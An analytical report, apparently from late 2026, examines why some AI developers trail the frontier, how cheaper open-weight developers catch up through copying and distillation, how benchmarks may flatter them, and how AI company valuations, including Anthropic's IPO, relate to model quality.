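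| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April | 148.9 | 12.4 | 4.1 | 9.0 |

Compute could explain about a third of Meta's and SpaceXAI's gaps in June and almost none of Google's. Google trailed mostly because its model was old. In February the model had been less than a point behind the leader, and rivals then had four months to improve on it. SpaceXAI's model was nine points behind on the day it came out, so its age was not the main problem. Its uncertainty range is the only one of the five that lies entirely below those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

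These results are consistent with Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, because that essay is about developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Training with a tenth of the compute lowers a model's score by about nine points, and having less compute also limits how many experiments a developer can run. Among companies that already have hundreds of thousands of chips, having somewhat more adds only a few points, and a better method or a more recent release can outweigh that. Even the tenfold disadvantage isn't always decisive, since the much poorer Chinese developer Z.ai matched Meta's score of 51 in July.

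### Why did Google fall behind?

Before the Gemini 4 models came out, *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that Google DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab". The firm attributed Google's poor results to departures from the reinforcement learning teams and poor allocation of compute. It said Google's AI researchers had competed with its cloud business for chips and lost, and it put Google's odds of reaching the top again at zero.

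Gemini 4 Carbon reached the top soon afterwards. The departures and the contest for chips may have delayed Google's flagship, but they didn't stop Google from building a leading model. Other explanations of why a company has fallen behind deserve similar caution, because outsiders can usually see that researchers left or that a model was late, but not whether one caused the other.

### Meta

Meta released the open-weight Llama 4 models in April 2025, to a cool reception. That summer it began recruiting researchers from rival laboratories, offering some of them enormous pay packages, and formed Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Meta also reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, its largest planned Llama 4 model, in favour of a closed model.

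Muse Spark followed in April 2026, about nine months after Meta created the new laboratory. Its ECI score was 3.3 points below the best at the time. Meta then released three more versions in five months and by September had overtaken OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index, though only selected partners could use the version it submitted. The larger Muse Wonder models arrived in October, but when the tests changed later that month, Meta fell behind Google and OpenAI again.

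Meta's models improved quickly once its new researchers had time to train some, which suggests that its problem had been its people or methods. But Meta also rented more computing capacity during this period, so the improvement may not be due to hiring alone. In April 2026, Epoch AI still thought it was too early to judge the results of the hiring campaign.

There is better evidence that Meta's other products took up compute. Its recommender systems used about half of its AI chips in mid-2025, which helps explain why such a rich company had only about 1 million H100-equivalents for its frontier laboratory. Epoch AI's estimate already excludes those chips, so they don't explain the rest of the gap.

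Meta's move away from open weights is a weak explanation, because publishing a model's parameters doesn't make the model less capable. Open release could still have mattered indirectly, for example if Meta had designed the Llama models to run on other people's hardware, but that is a guess.

Some of Meta's models score lower because Meta wanted them to be cheap, so their scores are a poor guide to the best model it can build. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) puts Muse Ember's cost at $0.14 per task, about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's $6.95. Ember's main weakness is factual knowledge, and it declines to answer 64% of the questions on one knowledge test.

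Low cost can't explain Muse Wonder's result, though. It scored 44 on version 5, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and cost slightly less per task, at $6.24. Meta did lead on one of the index's nine tests, GDP.pdf, where the highest score of any model went to Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version that Meta offers only through subscriptions to its coding product.

### SpaceXAI

xAI started eight years after OpenAI and two years after Anthropic. It tried to make up the time by building Colossus, which began running in 2024. By one measure this worked. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which had an ECI score of 147.1, level with OpenAI's o3.

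Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after Grok 4, with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and a score of 150.0. Grok 4 used about 7.6 times as much compute, which should have put it about eight points ahead if xAI's methods were as good as OpenAI's, but it scored three points lower. This 11-point shortfall means that xAI got about as much from its compute as OpenAI would have got from a sixteenth of it.

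The factor of 16 is very uncertain, because Epoch AI marks both compute figures as speculative and the ranges for the two scores overlap. If OpenAI used five times the estimated compute for GPT-5, the factor falls to about three. Epoch AI says more cautiously that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were "probably also inefficient for their size". Still, Grok 4 is the clearest example among these companies of a very large training run that produced no clear lead.

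xAI then almost stopped improving. Grok 4.3 Beta, released nine months after Grok 4, scored only 1.8 points higher, while the best score from any company rose by almost 11. A late start can't explain this, because xAI had already caught up once. Nor does a shortage of chips look likely. Besides the Colossus deal with Anthropic, SpaceX has also rented capacity to Google. A company that urgently needed more compute for its own models would have had little reason to do this.

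SpaceXAI recovered just as suddenly. Grok 4.5 came out in July, and in August Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with OpenAI's best model and 23 points above Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). It was also cheap, at $0.84 per task. SpaceXAI seems to have found better methods, although it may also have put more of its remaining compute into training. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

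In Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive within three to four weeks and "exceed all current models" after further training on SpaceX's own data. At the end of October, no SpaceXAI model scored above 50 on the new version of the index, eight points below the leader.

### Amazon

Amazon is one of the largest buyers of AI chips, but Epoch AI did not include it among the five frontier developers. Much of Amazon's capacity serves cloud customers, including Anthropic, whose models compete with Amazon's own. Nobody outside the company knows how much compute its own model team gets.

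On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model. The Rundown AI, in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that Ergo was about six months behind the best publicly available closed models. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, six months is about seven points.

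Amazon presented Ergo as a cheap American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, so its low cost was clearly deliberate. It is unclear whether Amazon could have built a leading model if it had wanted to, because a company that can't match the frontier could release the same model as one that has decided not to try. To find out, you would need to see the most capable model Amazon has trained, whatever it costs to run.

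Amazon also needs a leading model less than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because it earns money when its cloud customers use those companies' models. It therefore has a plausible motive to use its chips for other things, but this is weaker evidence than an account of how it actually divides them.

### Models the rankings miss

Both indices mostly cover released models, so a company's best model may be missing from them. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no ECI score.

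Reuters reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in tests of whether it behaves as intended. The day after the report, OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored four points higher than the model it replaced, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

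If the Astra model had improved by the same four points, GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored 57. That would have put OpenAI one point ahead of Meta in mid-October instead of three points behind. If no other company ranked between them, the release would have raised the correlation with compute by 0.3. The model was missing from the rankings because of OpenAI's release standards, not how much compute OpenAI had.

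In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The model doesn't exist yet, so Anthropic isn't withholding a capability it already has. But it is choosing not to use compute that it could have used for a frontier run. If the best score keeps rising at 14 points a year, a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points, roughly how far Anthropic would be expected to trail OpenAI because of its smaller stock of compute. The real loss may be smaller, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments.

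Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Companies have the most reason to hold back a model when it is unusually capable. Public rankings may therefore understate the leaders' capabilities more than those of companies further behind, making the gap look smaller than it is.

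## How do developers with far less money come close to the best models?

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI. Yet in July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, came third in Artificial Analysis' ranking. It scored 57, three points behind Claude Fable 5 and ahead of every model from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Poorer developers get this close mainly because they can copy methods that others have already shown to work and train on the answers of stronger models. Public benchmarks also make them look somewhat closer than they are.

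The spending figure doesn't include Moonshot, so the contrast is less clear than it sounds. Z.ai's best model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 in the same ranking, nine points behind the leader. Kimi K3 was also a large project, with 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), about four times as many as DeepSeek V3.

### Measuring a lag in months

Most of these poorer developers publish their models' weights, so researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The lag on a given day is the number of days since a closed model first scored at least as high as the best open-weight model then available.

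Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The lag was 52 days if measured to 23 October, when customers could first use the model through Moonshot's own service.

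Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight ECI points. Its earlier estimate was three months and seven points. The best score rises by about 14 points a year, or under five in four months. The eight-point gap is larger than that because closed models improve in jumps. The first closed model to pass an open model's score may beat it by several points on release, and the lag in months doesn't include that margin.

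The gap also varies widely around its average. According to 佘's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the best open-weight model's gap on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to three in October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the gap was back to 11 or 12 points by early December, partly because closed models had improved and partly because the tests had changed.

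Release dates also don't show when developers finished training their models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Anthropic may have finished training the model behind Fable 5 about 114 days before releasing it. Moonshot also needs time between training and release, so you can't simply add those days to the lag.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The idea that a near-frontier model can be very cheap owes a lot to DeepSeek, whose *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this bill for training V3:

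| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek ran the training on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, and it noted that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs.

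The number of chip-hours is believable. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so to finish in that many chip-hours, the chips must have averaged a third of their peak rate, which is ordinary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated a similar total, about 2.5 million chip-hours, using general scaling formulas, and concluded that DeepSeek had still followed the scaling laws.

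Developing V3 certainly cost much more than the $5.6 million final run. That run occupied the cluster for about 57 days, and renting the same chips for a full year at $2 an hour would cost $36 million. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at Z.ai (12.3%) or OpenAI (9.6%), DeepSeek's research compute for V3 cost $45 million to $58 million. Neither estimate includes salaries. The fair comparison for the $5.6 million is OpenAI's estimated spending on final runs in 2024, about $480 million for all the models it released, not its whole budget.

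MiniMax's widely quoted cost for its M1 model covers even less of the development. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists $0.53 million, which paid only for three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips. MiniMax had already pretrained the underlying model.

DeepSeek improved its models during 2025 with little additional training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the May version of its reasoning model R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that V3.2, released in December, took 4.2 × 10^24. DeepSeek's ECI score rose from 142.2 to 146.5 between the two, so nearly all of the improvement came from something other than compute. The best closed model's score rose by more over the same period, and DeepSeek went from about five points behind to about seven.

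### Inventing better methods

Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways for a poorer developer to make up for its lack of compute. One is to invent better methods faster than the leaders do. DeepSeek has a good record here. Its multi-head latent attention saves memory by compressing what the model stores about earlier text. Its GRPO method for reinforcement learning compares each attempt at a problem with other attempts at the same problem, so the developer needn't train a second model as a judge.

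Moonshot explains Kimi K3 in the same way. 佘 cites a company representative who attributed the improvement to original changes in the model's architecture. 佘 also lists a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), a form of attention that needs less computation, and a new mixture-of-experts design. 佘 is right that a developer can't get these by training on another model's answers. But a model with an original architecture can still learn from a rival's answers, so these changes don't settle where Kimi K3's abilities came from.

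A lack of money may push poorer developers to take risks, while the leaders may be more cautious because a failed experiment costs more in a training run many times larger. But testing a method takes compute, which the leaders have more of, and some methods help more at larger scale. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts a junior research scientist's salary at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

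The largest advances of the past decade came from rich organisations. Google and OpenAI developed the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models, though according to the essay, those inventions may not have needed much compute. But when a poorer developer publishes its methods, its richer rivals can use them too, so invention alone seems unlikely to close the gap.

### Copying what works

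A follower can also reimplement the leaders' methods. It may learn about them from papers or gossip, or by hiring people who used them, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough.

Outside language models, a small academic team came close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew only the outline of DeepMind's design but built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the training compute and scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

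Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI showed the first version of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is a guess. How well R1 matched o1 depends on the tests. Cloutier and colleagues found that the May 2025 version of R1 caught up with OpenAI's first preview of o1. The forum post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used other tasks and found that no open model had matched o1's advance after 11 months.

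Copying a rival's new method takes time, because even a developer that understood it on the day of release would still have to train a model with it. If training takes three months, as assumed in the essay, that alone would cause a lag about as long as the one Raschka measured.

Copying also hasn't freed followers from doing research. If Z.ai and MiniMax could simply copy finished recipes, final training runs should use most of their research compute, but those runs use less than a quarter of it. The leaders copy too, probably faster. The essay reports hearsay that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

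### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. This method favours the poorer developer much more clearly, because a company that already has the best model has no better one to learn from.

DeepSeek demonstrated this with its own models, using about 800,000 examples to train several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the trained models' scores on a mathematics contest (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

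| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The examples were about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 3,700 times as many. But Alibaba had already paid to pretrain the student models, and a developer without a decent pretrained model would have to make one first.

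How much compute distillation saves depends on the task. Getting the same results by pretraining alone would have taken several times the compute for GPQA and hundreds of times or more for MATH. The savings are smaller when measured across a range of tasks. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it contributed at most a factor of six. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the training cost of a later version, Olmo 3.1, at about $2.75 million.

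OpenAI's small models, which the essay treats as distilled from larger ones, provide similar evidence. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the small model scores 4.4 points lower on the ECI. The essay's guess is that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. That seems fair, given that the examples measure different things and none of them measures total compute. Distillation also can't replace all other training, because a model that works on long tasks has to learn from its own trial and error too.

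### The accusations

Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale, in breach of its terms. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described three campaigns, and in September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave new counts of exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's answer.

| Developer | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
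|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May–July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | |
| Z.ai | | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, 10 million exchanges would give MiniMax 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its Qwen student models.

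Moonshot drew the most attention. In July, Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science and technology adviser, accused it of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). OpenAI also accused the company of distillation in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) collects replies to the accusations. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, said that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 had launched on 15 July, so if the accusations were true, Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. Other AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output isn't under copyright. Caixin reported that China's commerce ministry said the American officials'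 claims had no basis in fact or law.

Xian's argument counts against the idea that Moonshot built Kimi K3 from Fable 5. It doesn't rule out some late training on Fable's answers, since distillation needs little data and Fable 5 had led Artificial Analysis' index since 9 June. It also doesn't address distillation from older models, and Anthropic's September report describes campaigns against its Opus models, which had been available for much longer.

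A better argument from 佘 is that Moonshot improved again with K3.1 Pro after American companies had tightened their defences. But Anthropic says most of Moonshot's traffic came between May and July, so Moonshot could have used that data for a model it released in October.

Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to emphasize distillation. Even if its counts of the Claude answers that developers collected are right, they don't measure how much those answers improved the developers' models. Just Security concludes that Chinese efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That is likely, but the amount a developer distilled is a poor guide to how well its models perform. By Anthropic's counts, Alibaba collected over six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet in July none of Alibaba's models scored above 50 on the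 Intelligence Index, where Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57.

### Do benchmarks flatter the followers?

Developers behind the leaders have a particular reason to tune their models to public tests, because they show they have caught up by matching the leaders' published scores.

*How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Estimates for a single model can also differ. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses the Intelligence Index, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 months behind at its release in April 2026. A commenter on the forum post tentatively matched it with models from November 2025, which would make the lag five months.

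Kimi K3.1 Pro provides such a check. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 at release, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. On version 5 of the index, which relies more on private questions, Opus 5.5 scored 58 again, while the gap EconoTimes reports implies a score of about 51 for Kimi. The gap more than doubled even though neither model had changed. As with Meta's drop in October, the new mix of tests may be part of the reason.

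Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity. They are still very capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* notes that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

However, Kimi K3 came close to the leading models on at least one demanding private test, which it couldn't have been trained on. AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of long office tasks, compares models' work in pairs and gives each model an Elo rating. Kimi K3 entered in second place with 1,547, behind Fable 5 at 1,583 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,495. On the usual Elo scale, a 36-point difference means that Fable 5's work would win about 55% of the time.

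Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for daily use, even though Kimi K3 may beat it on their selection of benchmarks. They credit this partly to the software that Anthropic builds around its models, so their preference isn't purely a judgement of the model.

### How wide a gap can followers close?

*Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying and distillation narrow a tenfold gap in compute but probably don't close it. The small and fairly steady lag fits this view quite well, because having a tenth of the compute doesn't put a developer very far behind.

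A model trained with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods scores about nine ECI points lower. The measured average gap is eight points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the leaders gain nine points in just under eight months, so a developer that always has a tenth of their compute should trail them by roughly that long. The lags on private benchmarks and in cybersecurity are close to eight months, and those on public tests are shorter. Followers could therefore stay this close just by keeping their methods about as good as the leaders'. The estimate is rough, because the nine-point figure comes from Llama models and nobody outside Moonshot knows how much compute it has.

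Some developers do a little better than their compute and release dates would predict. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. From compute alone, you would expect Kimi to score 9.5 points below GPT-5, but it scored only 1.8 points below. Kimi came out almost six months later, and general progress in methods over that time is worth about 3.4 points. That leaves 4.3 points unexplained, equivalent to about three times the compute. Distillation could account for a saving of that size, but so could Moonshot's own inventions or an error in the figure for GPT-5.

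Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are catching up with closed ones faster. They divide language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. That time has roughly halved with each era. It was 8.5 months for reasoning models. In the present era of agents, which began with Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.6 passed that model after 4.8 months.

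The leaders have also sped up. They released a new model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the present one. Open models now catch up in 4.8 months rather than 8.5, but the leaders release about three models in that time, compared with about two in 8.5 months at the old pace. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, and it scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI.

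The lag could still grow. American companies are building much larger data centres, and export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI names as Z.ai's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

### Following and leading

Part of a follower's saving comes from waiting. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, a developer that matches a model four months later needs only 55% of the original compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall to a tenth in about 15 months. A developer that uses a tenth of the compute sooner than that has to get the rest of the saving from copying, distillation or methods of its own.

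The leader also pays for finding out what doesn't work. OpenAI began developing reasoning models without knowing that the approach would succeed, while DeepSeek could see that it had. The ratio of DeepSeek's costs to OpenAI's therefore shows how much cheaper it is to reach a known level of capability, but gives little indication of what DeepSeek would have to spend to go beyond it.

A developer that relies on distillation also depends on the leaders to keep releasing their best models. Anthropic's pause on general releases of new frontier models partly tests how much distillation matters. If Chinese models keep improving at the same pace while the strongest versions of Claude stay private, that would suggest distillation mattered less than Anthropic believes. The test is only partial because Chinese developers could still distill other companies' models.

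The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. To take the lead, a poorer developer would need a method its richer rivals lack, and would have to stay ahead after they copied it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model so far, entered the Intelligence Index in fourth place.

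## Does a higher valuation mean a better model?

Among companies whose main business is AI models, the more valuable ones tend to have better models, but the difference can be small. In mid-2026 Anthropic was worth $965 billion and Moonshot $20 billion, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored only three points below Anthropic's best model on the Intelligence Index. Investors pay for expected profits, which depend on much more than capability. The order of events at Anthropic also suggests that model quality drove investment more than the reverse.

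Comparing valuation with model quality makes little sense for companies that mainly sell other things. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Apple was worth $5.1 trillion, Microsoft $3.8 trillion and Nvidia $3.6 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). None of the three is among the five frontier developers that Epoch AI compared.

### What investors pay for

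In principle, a company is worth all the cash it will ever generate for its owners, with a discount for delay and risk:

V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

V is the company's present value, C₁ the cash that investors expect in the first year, C₂ the cash in the second, and so on. The discount rate r is the yearly return investors demand for waiting and taking the risk. If the cash grows forever at a steady rate g that is lower than r, the sum simplifies to

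V = C₁/(r − g)

Suppose two companies have equally good models and each expects $10 billion of revenue next year. Company A has cheap compute and loyal customers. It keeps $2 billion of the revenue. Investors expect that amount to grow by 5% a year and demand a 10% return. Company B pays more for compute, so it keeps only $1 billion. Its customers can easily switch to a rival, so investors expect no growth and demand a 12.5% return.

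A: V = 2/(0.10 − 0.05) = $40 billion

B: V = 1/0.125 = $8 billion

A is worth five times as much as B. Halving A's profit reduces its value from $40 billion to $20 billion, removing its growth reduces it to $10 billion, and adding B's extra risk reduces it to $8 billion. Capability isn't in the formula, though a better model could raise a company's value by bringing in customers or allowing higher prices.

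Most of the profit that investors expect from AI companies is years away, so the companies' valuations are very sensitive to the discount rate. A profit of $100 billion in ten years is worth $39 billion today at 10% and $25 billion at 15%.

Valuations are also sensitive to costs. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that to justify a valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50% after the cost of serving customers. PitchBook put the margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. If it dropped below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of fair value would fall by 70% to 81%. A lasting rise in the price of rented chips could push the margin that low without making Claude any worse.

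Analysts and investors can value the same company very differently. In October 2026 the research firm New Constructs said that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). A month later, investors bought its shares at a price that implied a valuation ten times as high.

Many investors price companies without trying to value them. Damodaran (2026) draws this distinction in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* and expected investors to price both Anthropic and OpenAI. Pricing means multiplying a simple figure, such as a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year, by a multiple, which is what investors pay per dollar of that figure for other companies. If investors become keener on AI companies in general, the multiple rises for all of them, regardless of what each company's models can do.

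### How a private round sets the price

A private company's valuation usually comes from its latest funding round. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026 put its value above OpenAI's for the first time. The new investors bought 6.7% of the company, and the $965 billion valuation applies the price they paid to every share. Investors who thought the price was too high could stay out, so the valuation reflects the opinions of the most eager buyers.

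Those buyers usually get preferred shares, which carry rights that employees' ordinary shares lack. The most common is the right to get their money back first if the company sells for a low price. Suppose investors pay $1 billion for a tenth of a company, which gives it a valuation of $10 billion, and another company later buys it for $2 billion. The investors would get $200 million if they held ordinary shares, but the right to be repaid first gets them their whole $1 billion and leaves $1 billion for everyone else.

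A preferred share is therefore worth more than an ordinary one, and multiplying its price by the total number of shares overstates the company's value. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) examined the share terms of 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion and found that those valuations were on average 48% above their own estimates of the companies' value.

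Investments by suppliers can push a company's valuation up further. OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $840 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, according to *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026). Both investors earn money when AI developers buy computing power. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) describes such deals as circular, because start-ups immediately spend much of the investment on the investors' services.

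Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips and wouldn't otherwise have bought them. If half of the sale is profit, the chip maker gets $5 billion back, so the start-up's shares cost it only $5 billion. It can pay twice what the shares are worth and still break even. An investor with nothing to sell to the start-up would lose money at that price.

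Announced investments can also be larger than the amount a company has received. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, but $30 billion of that depended on Anthropic reaching milestones, according to Fortune (2026).

Suppliers also bought shares in Anthropic's stock-market listing. Anthropic (2026) announced that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought $26 billion of shares, about 22% of the total value sold. But they paid the same price as the public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), their shares have no votes but otherwise carry nearly the same rights as public ones. The price was therefore less open to distortion than in a private round that suppliers lead.

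### One day of trading

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. The next day they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Journalists reported valuations of $1.3 trillion, $1.5 trillion, $1.75 trillion and over $2 trillion, all of which are defensible. The figures differ because the share price moved and journalists counted different numbers of shares.

The basic share count includes only shares that already exist. In its 10 November filing, Anthropic expected a count of about 13.09 billion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). The company then sold 302 million more shares than planned, bringing the count to about 13.4 billion.

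The fully diluted count adds shares that might be issued later. About 2.8 billion would come from employees' options and stock awards, and Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* says the count also includes other securities that could convert into shares. ABC News' figure of $2.01 trillion at the opening price implies about 18 billion shares in total.

| Time | Share price | Value of 13.4 billion shares | Value of 18 billion shares |
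|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.11 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| Opening, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.49 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.75 trillion |

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which is the fully diluted value at the offer price. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) evidently used the basic share count and the closing price. The choice of share count matters even when the price doesn't change. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that on 10 November, a single price range of $70 to $78 produced headline valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion.

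Either count works for tracking one company over time, but comparing companies requires using the same count for each. Reports on private companies often don't specify which one they use.

Anthropic's fully diluted value fell by about $258 billion between the opening and the close, four times Z.ai's value in mid-2026, even though Anthropic had the same models all day. Some of the fall probably came from the wider market. The Nasdaq Composite index was up by more than 1% soon after the opening, but the main American indexes ended the day at seven-month lows because of worries about AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

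### When models improve and shares fall

Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) recounts that in the weeks before the listing, investors first discussed a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, then at most $1.5 trillion, and then, after a sharp fall in technology shares, about $1 trillion. Over the same six weeks, Anthropic increased its revenue and released Claude Fable 5.2, which topped the Intelligence Index.

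The fall in share prices affected the whole industry. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. None of these worries was that the models had got worse, and OpenAI and Google released stronger models that month.

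A better model can reduce the value of an AI company. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its value by about $590 billion, because DeepSeek's cheaply trained R1 made investors doubt that developers would keep buying so many chips. Nvidia's products were as good as before, and its shares recovered within months.

Economists use event studies to measure such reactions. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market and subtract that from what it actually did:

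abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

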